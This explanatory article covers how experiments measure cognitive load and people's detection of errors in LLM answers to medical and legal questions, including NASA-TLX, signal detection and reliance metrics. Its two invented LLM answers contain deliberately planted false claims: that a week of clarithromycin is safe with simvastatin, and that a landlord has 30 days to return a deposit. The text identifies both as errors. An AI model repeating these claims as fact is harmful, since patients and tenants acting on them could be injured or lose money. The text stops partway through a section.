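# Cognitive load and mental load in experiments that ask people to assess LLM answers to medical and legal questions

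## What does a person have to do to check an LLM's medical or legal answer?

Cognitive load is the burden that a task puts on working memory, the limited store in which a person holds and combines information while thinking. Educational psychologists developed the idea to explain why students struggle with complex material, and researchers in other fields now use it to explain mistakes at work, such as accepting wrong advice from a computer. Most research on that mistake comes from aviation and industrial process control, according to *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017). Doctors, lawyers, patients and tenants can now make a similar mistake when they judge a large language model's answers to their questions. It is hard to say whether a heavier load makes them miss more errors, because few experiments on such answers have deliberately varied load.

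A large language model (LLM) is a program that learns the patterns of language from a very large body of text and uses them to write new text. Its errors can read as fluently as its correct statements. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this happens because training fits the model to plausible language, and the usual tests reward a confident guess over an admission of uncertainty. When they asked one model for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

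### Two answers with one error each

Suppose that a man who takes simvastatin, a drug that lowers cholesterol, gets a prescription for a week of the antibiotic clarithromycin. He asks an LLM whether he can take both, and reads this invented answer:

> Simvastatin lowers cholesterol. Some other medicines raise the amount of simvastatin in your blood, which can damage your muscles. Grapefruit juice can also affect simvastatin, so it should be avoided. A week of clarithromycin is too short to cause this problem, so you can take both as normal. Your pharmacist should know about any other medicines you take.

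The fourth sentence is false. Drug Safety Update's *Simvastatin* (2012), a bulletin from the UK medicines regulator, lists clarithromycin as contraindicated, meaning that patients on simvastatin should not take it, and makes no exception for short courses. Experimenters would call the sentence a planted error, which is a mistake they insert or deliberately leave in an answer so they can score whether people detect it.

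Now suppose that a woman has moved out of a flat in England, which she rented on an assured periodic tenancy. Fourteen days ago she and her landlord agreed that she would get back £900 of her £1,000 deposit. He has not paid. She asks how long he has, and reads:

> On an assured periodic tenancy, your landlord had to put your deposit in a government-approved scheme within 30 days of getting it. Once the two of you agree how much you will get back, he has 30 days to return it. If you cannot agree, the scheme offers a free service for settling disputes. If he never protected the deposit, a court may order him to pay you up to three times its value.

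The second sentence is the planted error. According to the UK government's guidance, *Tenancy deposit protection*, the landlord has 10 days from the agreement. He is already 4 days late, and a tenant who believes the answer will wait another 16 days before she complains.

Both readers have to go through the same steps. The working memory entries in the table below are inferred from what each step involves, not measured.

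| Step | Medicines answer | Deposit answer | Use of working memory | Can a lay reader do it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understand the question | He already takes one drug; the other is new | The two sides have agreed on the sum | Light | Yes |
| Hold the facts in mind | Two drug names, a one-week course, a risk to muscles | Two time limits, each with its own starting point | Heavy | Yes, with effort |
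| Notice a doubtful claim | Why would a week be too short? | Nothing in the text looks odd | Heavy: each claim against the others and against prior knowledge | Sometimes |
| Recall or look up the rule | Clarithromycin and simvastatin do not go together | 10 days from the agreement | Light for an expert who remembers the rule; heavier for someone who must keep the claim in mind while searching | No: needs a reference or an adviser |
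| Decide | Do not take both; ask the prescriber | The landlord is late | Moderate: claim, rule and case together | Only after the look-up |

Noticing a possible error is a step that people can easily miss, because nothing prompts them to do it. A careful patient might wonder about the one-week exception if he still remembers the second sentence when he reaches the fourth. The tenant has no such clue, because her answer is consistent and the wrong figure repeats one that is correct in the previous sentence.

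A reader who doubts an answer still has to verify it, which means checking it against another source. For the medicines, a patient can easily start this check but will find it hard to finish alone. The NHS's *Cautions with other medicines*, a page for people on simvastatin, tells them to inform a doctor or pharmacist if they take clarithromycin, and the NHS page for people on clarithromycin mentions simvastatin. Neither page gives the patient a fixed rule. The doctor may lower the dose, choose another statin or stop the simvastatin for a while, so the patient still needs to phone a doctor or pharmacist to complete the check.

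The tenant can find her rule in a minute, but she can also make mistakes while looking. If she searches the government page for "30 days", she will find the phrase twice, both times about other duties of the landlord, and may take this as confirmation. An older copy of *Tenancy deposit protection* could also mislead her, because it ties the landlord's duty to assured shorthold tenancies, which assured periodic tenancies replaced on 1 May 2026. If she trusted it, she might reject the first sentence of the answer, which is true, and accept the second. Opening the right source does not guarantee that she will judge the answer correctly either. Lyell and colleagues cite human-factors studies in which some people followed wrong advice even though they had looked at all the information they needed to refute it.

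### Load, effort and performance

"Load" can refer to the task or to the person doing it. Paas and Van Merriënboer (1994), in *Instructional Control of Cognitive Load in the Training of Complex Cognitive Tasks*, separate three dimensions of cognitive load. Mental load is the demand that a task and its surroundings impose, regardless of how much effort the person makes. Mental effort is the capacity the person actually gives to the task. Performance is the result, such as speed or the number of errors.

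Their example is a pair of mazes. Maze A is more complex than maze B, so its mental load is higher for everyone. People will often put more effort into A as well, but they may instead put little effort into A and try very hard on B, and people who know A well and have never seen B will work harder on B. People usually perform better on B, but somebody who tries hard enough on A may do as well on it, or better.

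Likewise, with the deposit answer, a housing solicitor who sees at once that the limit is 10 days makes little effort and is right, while a tenant who skims the answer and accepts 30 days also makes little effort but is wrong. Low effort on its own therefore doesn't show whether someone checked the answer well. Researchers face a more awkward problem when people respond to a higher mental load with more effort and perform just as well, because an error count won't show the extra effort. If readers miss equally many errors in an easy and a hard condition, the load may have had no effect on them, or they may have worked harder to make up for it. Only a separate measure of effort, such as a rating after each case, can help to distinguish these possibilities.

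Paas and Van Merriënboer also say that novelty, time pressure, punishment for mistakes and noise raise cognitive load, as complexity does. So the same medicines answer is more demanding to check in a crowded pharmacy at closing time than at a quiet desk.

Cognitive load theory, which the psychologist John Sweller developed for teaching, divides load by its source. *From Cognitive Load Theory to Collaborative Cognitive Load Theory* gives two sources that add together:

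- Intrinsic load comes from the material itself. It grows with the number of elements that a person must process at the same time because they depend on one another, which *Undesirable Difficulty Effects in the Learning of High-Element Interactivity Materials* calls element interactivity. That simvastatin lowers cholesterol is a fact a reader can take in by itself. To judge the fourth sentence of the medicines answer, he must relate two drugs, a mechanism and the length of a course.
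- Extraneous load comes from the way someone presents the material. If the deposit answer gave the two time limits three paragraphs apart, in the language of a statute, the tenant would have more to do and the rule would still be 10 days.

Some accounts of cognitive load also include germane load, the working memory a person devotes to dealing with intrinsic load. The educational psychologist Slava Kalyuga considers it essentially the same as intrinsic load and possibly redundant, and the concept isn't needed to describe the two answers.

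People who know a subject need less working memory to check an answer about it. Estimates of working memory capacity run from about seven units of information (George Miller) to about four (Nelson Cowan), according to *Advancing the study of solving linear equations with negative pronumerals*, but a familiar body of knowledge counts as a single unit. A pharmacist may well hold "simvastatin with clarithromycin" as one unit that includes whether the drugs are safe together, while a patient has to hold each piece of information separately. *Evidence-based teaching* uses medical diagnosis as its example of a task with high intrinsic load, and adds that the load is lower for people with extensive prior knowledge.

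Mental load and intrinsic load differ here. For Paas and Van Merriënboer, mental load is independent of the person, so the pharmacist and the patient face the same mental load. For Sweller's followers, intrinsic load depends on what the person already knows, so the pharmacist's is lower. An experimenter who gives both groups the same text therefore holds mental load constant, but not intrinsic load. The theory also needs to be applied with care because it is about learning, whereas the patient wants to avoid a mistake and need not remember anything afterwards. Researchers do apply it beyond the classroom. *Cognitive Load Measurement Methods for Usability Testing*, for example, uses intrinsic and extraneous load to assess software. But evidence that load harms learning does not show that it also harms the detection of errors.

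Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, mostly use the term "mental workload", which covers both demand and effort. In their widely used questionnaire, the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), people rate mental, physical and temporal demands, effort, frustration and perceived performance, according to *Timing and Frequency of Mental Effort Measurement*. From a single total score on such a questionnaire, researchers can't tell whether the task became more demanding or the person tried harder.

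### Automation bias, complacency and two types of error

Both invented answers are decision support, meaning that a system gives advice on a decision that a person still makes. Automation bias is the tendency to let that advice replace finding and weighing information oneself. The definition goes back to the psychologist Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues. *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes it as saying that people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". A doctor who would normally open a drug reference before prescribing, but doesn't because the LLM has already replied, shows automation bias even if the reply is correct, although nobody will notice the bias in that case.

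When the advice is wrong, the bias can lead to two types of error. A person makes a commission error by following the advice, as when the patient takes both drugs or the tenant waits until day 30. A person makes an omission error by missing a problem because the system did not point it out. Suppose the medicines answer had no fourth sentence, only the general warning and the advice on grapefruit juice. A patient who concluded that clarithromycin was safe because the answer contained no specific warning about it would make an omission error. The two errors are easier to tell apart with a prescribing system, which either displays an alert or does not, than with prose, which can reassure by what it leaves out. Researchers also use the broader word overreliance for any acceptance of wrong advice.

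Automation complacency is insufficient checking of a system that usually works, and it becomes visible when people miss a failure or notice it late. A pharmacist who has read forty sound answers in a morning and approves the forty-first without properly checking it is complacent. Challen, Denny and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety*, describe a busy clinician who stops considering alternatives once a usually predictable system agrees with the diagnosis. They add that people are least likely to catch errors when the system has been generally reliable, when they have several tasks at once and at the end of a shift. The clinician example could equally illustrate automation bias. Researchers typically treated complacency and bias separately until a review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), proposed a single model based on attention.

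### The standard experiment, and where load comes into it

In most experiments on the subject, a participant receives a case, sees an answer or a piece of advice, and gives a judgement or a decision. The experimenters compare this response with the one they decided beforehand was correct. Some of the answers shown must be correct, or a participant could get full marks by rejecting everything.

Lyell and colleagues provide a clear model from before LLMs. They asked 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree to prescribe for nine invented patients in a simulated electronic system. Each case included one medicine the patient should not have, and the team wrote the cases with hospital doctors and pharmacists so that the error would be beyond dispute. A clinical pharmacist rated one of the nine errors as potentially lethal and five as serious. In some cases the system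 gave a correct alert. In others it missed the real error and raised an alert about a safe medicine, so a student could make both an omission error and a commission error in the same case. In the remaining cases it gave no alerts, which showed how often students made errors without them. Students could use a standard drug reference throughout. The experimenters told them that the alerts were highly accurate but occasionally incorrect, and that they should always check.

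This experiment varied load. The simple cases had six pieces of information, including three medicines to prescribe, and the complex cases had seventeen, including eight medicines. Any piece might interact with any other, so a simple case had 15 possible pairs and a complex case had 136. A student can dismiss most pairs at a glance, but the difference gives some idea of how quickly a case's intrinsic load can grow. In another condition, the system interrupted students while they were reading drug information and made them find and remember three facts to calculate a dose.

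A researcher who varies load should also check whether participants felt the difference. The experiment in *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) did this with a chatbot. Before making a decision, participants had either a simple dialogue with it or a complex one that involved arithmetic and things to remember. Average ratings of mental demand rose from 1.97 with the simple dialogue to 3.28 with the complex one, and ratings of effort rose from 2.00 to 2.98, so participants did feel the difference. The experiment was about bias in people's decisions, not their ability to find errors in medical or legal answers.

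Other researchers measure load without setting out to vary it. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) compares prompts that make people stop and think before accepting an AI system's plan. Participants rated their load under each version, and the average ratings did not differ reliably. In medicine, *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* describes a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI system. With the system, their confidence rose and their self-rated cognitive burden fell, even when they changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. Such ratings can show that a task felt easier but not that load caused an error, because a hard case may independently raise both the ratings and the number of errors.

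In some experiments, load is only a possible explanation for the results. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, had 24 people judge 15 LLM answers to questions from a test of critical thinking. Seven answers contained planted errors. In their fitted model, the chance of judging a faulty answer correctly was 54% for medium-length answers, 25% for short ones and 31% for long ones. They suggest that longer explanations may place more load on working memory, but they neither measured load nor varied it separately from length. With only seven faulty answers spread over three lengths, the pattern could also come from the particular questions. They placed each error in the final conclusion and left the reasoning before it intact. A reader could in principle catch such an error by comparing parts of the text, but the tenant could not discover that way that 30 should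 be 10.

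## How are mental load and error detection measured?

To find out whether a heavier load makes people miss errors, researchers have to measure load and detection separately. If the only evidence of a heavy load is that readers missed more errors, load can't also explain the misses. Researchers therefore ask people how demanding a task was, or infer the load from their behaviour or from changes in their bodies. To measure detection, they can count the planted errors that a reader misses, but a higher count doesn't show whether she has become worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones or just readier to accept whatever she reads.

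### Ratings of load

One of the two parts of the NASA Task Load Index is a set of ratings on six scales. According to NASA's manual, participants finish a task and then mark a position on a line for each scale, which gives a rating from 0 to 100. The mental demand question, as reproduced in HRI Scale Database's *NASA Task Load Index (TLX)* (2025), is about how much mental and perceptual activity the task required. Temporal demand means time pressure. The performance line runs from good to poor, so a high rating means that participants think they did badly.

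The participant then sees every possible pair of the six scales, 15 pairs in all, and picks the scale in each pair that contributed more to her workload. A scale's weight is the number of times she picked it, from 0 to 5. To get the overall score, the researcher multiplies each rating by its weight, adds up the results and divides by 15. Suppose that the tenant with the £900 deposit rates the work of checking her answer like this:

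| Scale | Rating | Weight | Rating × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 400 |
| Physical demand | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| Temporal demand | 60 | 4 | 240 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| Total | 305 | 15 | 980 |

Her weighted score is 980 / 15 = 65.3. Some researchers skip the pairwise comparisons and take the plain average of the ratings, which gives 305 / 6 = 50.8. Much of the gap comes from physical demand, which hardly matters for reading. It has no weight in the weighted score but makes up a sixth of the plain average, which would be 60 without it. The plain average is also less sensitive to mental demand here. If a harder answer raised her mental demand rating by 12 points and changed nothing else, the weighted score would rise by 4 points and the plain average by 2.

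NASA introduced the weights because people mean different things by workload and tasks load people in different ways. But Virtanen, Mansikka and colleagues (2021) point out in *Weight watchers* that a participant has no direct way to express that two scales matter equally, and that if she chooses consistently, only one order of importance is possible. Consistent choices therefore always produce the weights 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, as the tenant's did. The participant's top scale then makes up a third of the total weight and her bottom scale none of it, even if she thought them almost equally important. The HRI Scale Database records that the original publication reported a test of the scale's validity but no measure of its reliability.

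The bigger problem for research on error detection is that the total mixes demand with effort. NASA groups the mental, physical and temporal scales as demands on the person, and effort, frustration and performance as the person's interaction with the task. A reader who rates mental demand at 80 and effort at 30 has the same unweighted total as one who rates them at 30 and 80, if their other four ratings match. Researchers can avoid this by reporting the two scales separately. Even then, the mental demand rating doesn't quite measure mental load, because a pharmacist will probably rate the simvastatin answer as less demanding than a patient does.

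Fred Paas's own scale has a single item. It asks how much mental effort a person invested, with nine options from "very, very low" to "very, very high". By design it tracks effort rather than demand, and because it takes a few seconds, participants can complete it after every answer. It has several weaknesses:

- It can't separate an expert's low effort from a skimmer's.
- People differ in what they call high effort, so it is safer to compare one person's ratings across conditions than to compare different people.
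- Some researchers ask how difficult the task was instead. That makes it a rating of demand, though they may still report it as cognitive load.

NASA found that single overall ratings of workload varied considerably more between raters than weighted TLX scores did, which is another reason for caution about one-item scales. The manual also reports that, in two simulations, people gave much the same workload ratings while watching a replay of the task as they had during it. This gives some support for collecting ratings after a task, but it doesn't show that participants can rate twenty LLM answers from memory at the end of a session.

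Mental load ratings are especially hard to interpret when they don't change. In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) gave 19 current or former graduate students an LLM's answers to a question, such as whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn. Each participant filled in the NASA-TLX after reading a single answer, after reading a set of ten, and after reading another set of ten with similar passages highlighted. The researchers expected ten answers to be a heavier load than one, so the study both varied load and measured it, but the ratings did not differ significantly.

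Swoopes and colleagues argue that anyone who engages fully with ten answers must have a heavier load than someone who reads one. They suggest that the participants may not have engaged enough for their ratings to rise, but also that the difference may have been too small to register, that the study may have had too few people to detect it, and that the ten answers may have been too similar to be challenging. The time limits allowed skimming, as participants had up to two minutes for one answer and up to four for ten. If they skimmed, the mental load rose but their mental effort didn't, and it's impossible to tell from the ratings whether this happened. A non-significant difference among 19 people is weak evidence that the load was equal.

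### Load in behaviour and in the body

A secondary task shows how much capacity the main task leaves free. While a participant checks an answer, for example, she also presses a key whenever she hears a tone. If she responds more slowly than she does with nothing else to do, the researcher infers that checking is taking up working memory. This measure tracks effort. When she stops checking and just waits for the tones, her responses speed up, although the answer is as demanding as before. (Experimenters also use secondary tasks to raise load, which is a different purpose.)

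A secondary task can measure mental load only if it competes with the main task for the same mental resources. *Measuring Mental Workload Variations in Office Work Tasks using fNIRS* (Midha, Maior and colleagues, 2021) describes a theory that explains why people can talk while driving but can't safely text, since both texting and driving need the eyes and hands. Similarly, a reader might respond to tones easily even when an answer takes all her verbal capacity. A verbal secondary task, such as remembering a list of words, would compete more directly with reading, but it would also change the reading that the researcher wants to measure.

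Reading time is easier to collect and doesn't interrupt participants, but it is only loosely related to effort. People may take longer because they are checking carefully, reading slowly or distracted, and they may finish quickly because they are skimming or have expertise. Researchers also have to allow for the length of the answer. Interaction logs, which record what people do on the screen, contain more detail. For example, they can show that a participant opened a drug reference, which is direct evidence that the participant started to verify the answer.

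In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used such logs to study 77 people who worked with an LLM that deliberately gave false information. The participants ranked items for survival on the moon or in a desert, summarised a scientific article and planned a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers planted 11 errors for the article task and 20 for the trip task, and scored overreliance on these two tasks by the share of planted errors that ended up in a participant's work. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying, pasting and any pause longer than three seconds. The researchers then cut the recordings into windows of 10 to 60 seconds and used a clustering algorithm to group similar windows.

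Some of the groups were associated with high or low overreliance. On the trip task, people with high overreliance copied and pasted five or six times in a minute, often whole paragraphs, while people with low overreliance did so one to three times and sometimes edited what they had pasted. On the article and trip tasks, the groups with high overreliance never showed a period of scrolling through the task page near the start. The researchers interpret this scrolling as careful reading.

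Pauses were a poor sign that people were checking the LLM's answer. On the survival task, one group of nine people paused for a long time, typed and deleted text in the LLM's window, and then accepted its answer anyway. A study that measured only time on the task might have counted them as careful.

Liu and colleagues did not vary or measure load, so we can't tell from the logs whether heavily loaded people paste more. They connect pasting with fast, low-effort thinking, which is plausible but an inference. Their overreliance score is also an imperfect measure of detection, because a participant who wrote a very short summary would carry over few planted errors even if she noticed none. On the trip task, the LLM gave its false information when people asked about the relevant topic, so a participant who asked less may have had fewer errors to catch.

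Bodily measures run continuously and don't depend on what people report. Pupils widen slightly when people think hard, so pupil size tracks effort. But pupils respond much more strongly to light, and they also widen with excitement or alarm. A frightening sentence about muscle damage could therefore have the same effect as a difficult one, and a bright page can hide the effect of either. Experimenters have to keep screen brightness constant, which may be impossible if participants can open other websites to verify an answer.

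Two other methods measure brain activity. Electroencephalography (EEG) picks up electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) uses light to measure changes in blood oxygen, usually in the prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead that people use for reasoning and working memory. According to Midha and colleagues, EEG follows rapid changes well but is poor at locating them, and movement easily disturbs it. Movement disturbs fNIRS less, so a participant can sit at a desk and type. Both methods track the effort a person makes rather than the effort the task requires, so a person who gives up on a difficult answer may show less activity.

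Midha and colleagues tested fNIRS on 20 people who did office tasks at three levels of difficulty. In the reading task, participants read simple material about their own field, then an academic article, and then more of the article while counting how often the word "the" appeared. Activity in the prefrontal cortex differed between these levels. It did not differ significantly between the levels of a writing task, although participants reported different workloads. The reading result is encouraging for research on LLM answers, which people mostly read. But the hardest reading condition added a counting task, which is a cruder change than replacing one answer about a drug with another.

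Russell, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Neural and Cognitive Impacts of AI*, measured load in LLM users with the unweighted NASA-TLX (a self-report questionnaire), fNIRS and a wristband that recorded heart rate and skin conductance. Twenty people aged 18 to 25 answered reading comprehension questions, planned an event, wrote a poem and reflected on a favourite album or film. They did each kind of task once with Microsoft's Copilot and once without it, so the study varied access to the assistant rather than load itself. With Copilot, participants rated their workload lower on every task except the personal reflection. The researchers found no corresponding change in brain activity, heart rate or skin conductance.

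It isn't clear which measure to believe. Participants may have made less effort without fNIRS detecting the change. The researchers suggest that the differences in difficulty may have been too small to show up, and they had fNIRS data from only 14 people after excluding six, four of them because of noisy recordings. fNIRS did detect some differences, as one of its measures showed more activity during personal reflection than during reading or planning. Alternatively, the ratings may partly reflect how pleasant the work was, because enjoyment rose on the same three tasks on which rated workload fell. Either way, a drop in rated load is not enough to conclude that people's brains were less busy. The experiment also didn't test error detection, because Copilot answered the reading questions easily and participants got more of them right with its help.

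### Hits, false alarms and the threshold between them

Suppose a reader sees a mixture of sound answers and answers with a planted error, and calls each one sound or faulty. Her hit rate, H, is the share of faulty answers she calls faulty, and her false-alarm rate, F, is the share of sound answers she calls faulty. Signal detection theory combines these rates into a measure of her ability to tell faulty answers from sound ones and a measure of her caution in calling answers faulty.

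The theory assumes that every answer arouses some degree of suspicion in the reader, and that faulty answers arouse more on average. She calls an answer faulty if her suspicion passes a certain threshold. In the standard version, suspicion follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) for each kind of answer, and the two curves have the same width. Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between their centres in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of her threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

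d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0, higher proportions give positive values and lower ones give negative values. If she can't tell the two kinds of answers apart at all, H equals F and d′ is 0. If c is positive, she is reluctant to call answers faulty, and if it is negative, she readily calls them faulty.

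Take a reader who catches 70% of faulty answers and wrongly rejects 20% of sound ones. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.20) is −0.842, her d′ is 1.37 and her c is 0.16. Now suppose that under a heavier load her hit rate falls to 50%. What that fall means depends on her false alarms:

| Condition | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct if half the answers are faulty | Correct if one in ten is faulty |
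|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light load | 70% | 20% | 1.37 | 0.16 | 75% | 79% |
| Heavy load, more acceptance | 50% | 9% | 1.34 | 0.67 | 71% | 87% |
| Heavy load, worse discrimination | 50% | 32% | 0.47 | 0.23 | 59% | 66% |

With 9% false alarms, she tells faulty answers from sound ones almost as well as before, but she needs stronger suspicion before she rejects an answer. If she returned to her old threshold, she would again catch about 70% of the errors. With 32% false alarms, her threshold has hardly moved, but she has become worse at telling faulty answers from sound ones. To catch 70% of the errors, she would have to reject about 52% of the sound answers. An experiment that contained only faulty answers would record a 50% miss rate in both cases and could not tell the two cases apart.

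Researchers need enough correct and faulty answers to calculate d′. With the seven faulty answers that Friedman and colleagues used, one participant's hit rate can only change in steps of 14 percentage points. If she catches every error, the z-score of her hit rate is infinite and d′ can't be calculated. A common correction adds a half to the number of hits and one to the number of faulty answers. For example, five out of five becomes 5.5 out of 6, or 92%. Researchers adjust false alarms in the same way. The correction makes it possible to calculate d′, but five answers still provide no more information than before.

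A hit doesn't prove that the reader found the error, either. A patient might call the simvastatin answer faulty because he doubts its true sentence about grapefruit juice, and still believe the false one about a short course of clarithromycin. Experimenters can guard against this by asking participants to mark the faulty sentence and correct it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that LLM answers may be only partly correct, so the choice between "sound" and "faulty" simplifies cases like the deposit answer, in which only one sentence is wrong.

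### How far advice changes a judgement

Many experimenters ask for a judgement before people see the advice and again afterwards. When the judgement is a number, they can calculate the weight of advice, which Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, define as

weight of advice = (final judgement − initial judgement) / (advice − initial judgement)

If the tenant first guesses that her landlord has 14 days, reads 30 in the LLM's answer and settles on 26, the weight of advice is (26 − 14) / (30 − 14) = 0.75, meaning she moved three quarters of the way towards the LLM's figure. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which the average weight was about 0.3, and a study of general practitioners assessing cancer risk with an AI system in which it was 0.54.

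The weight of advice doesn't measure error detection, because it doesn't depend on whether the advice is right. If the LLM had correctly replied 10 days and the tenant had moved from 14 to 11, the weight would again be 0.75. The formula also divides by zero if her first guess equals the advice. If she moves away from the advice, from 14 to 6 after reading 30, the weight is −0.5, which many researchers would change to 0. An alternative formula divides the size of her move by the sum of that move and her remaining distance from the advice, which keeps every result between 0 and 1. For the same move from 14 to 6, it gives 8 / (24 + 8) = 0.25, as if she had followed the advice a little.

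Accepted negative consultations, in which a person who is right at first receives wrong advice and changes to a wrong judgement, are more relevant to safety. Rosbach and colleagues counted these cases among 28 pathology experts who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI system's predictions. The experiment also varied time pressure, one source of load, by setting a time limit for half of the images. The experts accepted a negative consultation in about 7% of their AI-assisted estimates.

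For that figure, the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the same side of 25% as the true value, a threshold that matters for DNA sequencing. An expert who moved from 24% to 26% when the truth was 20% could therefore add to the count, while one who moved from 30% to 70% when the truth was 30% could not. Partly for this reason, the researchers measured the size of the deviations separately. They also divided the count by all AI-assisted estimates, including those in which the system was right and nobody could have accepted a negative consultation. Because the experts repeated the task only with AI, some of the changes may be ordinary inconsistency, which is common in this kind of estimate.

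Max Schemmer and his colleagues avoid the problem of the denominator with two rates, which *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces from their 2023 paper:

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers cases in which the person is wrong at first and the advice is right. It is the share of these cases in which the final judgement is right.
- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers cases in which the person is right at first and the advice is wrong. It is the share of these cases in which the person stays right.

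Here is an invented example with 100 yes-or-no judgements about whether patients can take two drugs together:

| Initial judgement | Advice | Cases | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 60 | 60 |
| Wrong | Right | 20 | 15 |
| Right | Wrong | 10 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 |

RAIR is 15 / 20 = 75% and RSR is 6 / 10 = 60%. The four accepted negative consultations are 4% of all judgements but 40% of the cases in which one could happen. Anyone comparing studies has to check which of these figures the researchers report.

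Both rates leave out the cases in which the person and the advice agree from the start because, as *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) explains, without an initial disagreement it isn't clear that the person relied on the system. According to *Explain To Decide* (2023), researchers often use simpler measures instead, the percentage of correct advice that people follow and the percentage of incorrect advice that they ignore. In the example, these would be 94% (75 out of 80) and 30% (6 out of 20). They differ greatly from RAIR and RSR because they include the agreements. The 94% overstates the advice's influence, since in 60 of those cases the person already had the right answer.

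However, RSR has a serious gap when the participants are lay people. A tenant who has no idea how long her landlord has, or who also guesses 30 days, is not right at first, so her acceptance of the wrong answer doesn't count towards RSR. In the example, wrong advice left 14 people with a wrong judgement, and RSR covers only four of them. RSR measures whether advice overturned correct judgements, but the 30% figure is more useful for judging how many errors got through.

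Asking for an initial judgement may also alter what the experiment measures. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) assumes that people can make their own prediction before they consult the system, but patients and tenants often ask an LLM because they can't. Participants who have to answer first may think harder about the case, or may defend their guess afterwards. Most research nevertheless asks for an initial judgement. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI advice when they should, and 20 of them used a sequence of judgements. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the results may not carry over to doctors and lawyers.

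### Why trust ratings and overall accuracy are not enough

Trust is an attitude, distinct from the behaviour of following advice. Raees and Papangelis point out that people may have to rely on a system that they don't trust much. A tenant who can't afford a solicitor might be in that position. Ibrahim and colleagues add that people rely on systems to save time or reduce their workload. So load may change how much people check, which is the effect a load experiment is meant to detect, even if their trust stays the same.

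Researchers who have compared ratings with behaviour have found a moderate connection. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much people said they relied on an AI system and how often they agreed with its advice, which means the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in agreement. People who agree with an accurate system are usually right to do so, so agreement doesn't measure error. To infer error detection from trust ratings, a researcher would need to know how the ratings relate to the acceptance of wrong answers in particular.

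Overall accuracy can hide the errors that advice causes. In the 100 drug judgements, the person was right 70 times before the advice and 81 times after it, but these totals don't show that the advice overturned four correct judgements. Overall accuracy can also hide a trade-off between two kinds of success. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations with examples had a higher RAIR than those who saw explanations based on features, but a lower RSR than those who saw no explanation.

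If most of the advice in an experiment is correct, people can improve their score just by agreeing more, without getting better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the share of cases in which people responded appropriately to advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But there was no reliable evidence that the effect of explanations on people's willingness to follow advice depended on whether the advice was correct.

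Overall accuracy can be misleading, as the signal detection example shows. The heavier load makes the reader in that example more accepting. If one answer in ten is faulty, her accuracy rises from 79% to 87% because she rejects fewer sound answers, but the share of errors she misses also rises, from 30% to 50%. Someone who accepted every answer without reading it would be correct 90% of the time and miss every error.

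## Why might mental load lead someone to accept a wrong answer?

A tenant who accepts the wrong 30-day limit at the end of a tiring day may have tried to check it and lost track. Or she may have had attention to spare but never tried to check. A shorter answer might have helped her if she lost track, but probably not if she never tried.

Research on advice and belief contains four accounts of such misses. They differ on what happens to effort and detection as mental load rises:

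- Overload: checking needs working memory, and the task has used it up. As mental load rises, the reader works harder until she has no capacity left. Beyond that point she misses more errors despite her effort, and she may also reject more sound answers because she muddles their details.
- Under-investment: the reader has capacity to spare but doesn't spend it. Her effort is low, and she misses errors even when the mental load is light.
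- Cost and benefit: the reader checks when checking is cheap compared with what she expects to gain from it. A heavier mental load leads to more missed errors if it makes checking more expensive, but higher stakes or a convenient reference can offset this.
- Acceptance by default: to understand a claim is to believe it briefly, and rejecting it takes a further step that needs effort. Load interrupts that step, so the reader accepts more false claims but does no worse with true ones.

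### Too little capacity or too little effort

The answer about medicines shows how overload might happen. If someone talks to the patient while he reads it, he may forget the second sentence before he needs it to question the fourth. A good measure of effort would show that he is trying to check the answer.

The under-investment explanation assumes that people rarely think as hard as they can when less effort will do. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, use the term "satisficers" for people who put in only enough effort to get a satisfactory result. They also describe an earlier experiment in which participants accepted fewer wrong predictions when the design forced them to think, for example by making them wait for the AI system's explanation. This suggests that participants had capacity they weren't using.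 But they also accepted fewer correct predictions, so they may partly have become more reluctant to follow any advice.

Older research on decision support doesn't clearly support either account. In monitoring experiments, people missed failures mainly when they had other tasks at the same time, but in e-prescribing, missed errors were associated with lower load.

### When is checking worth the effort?

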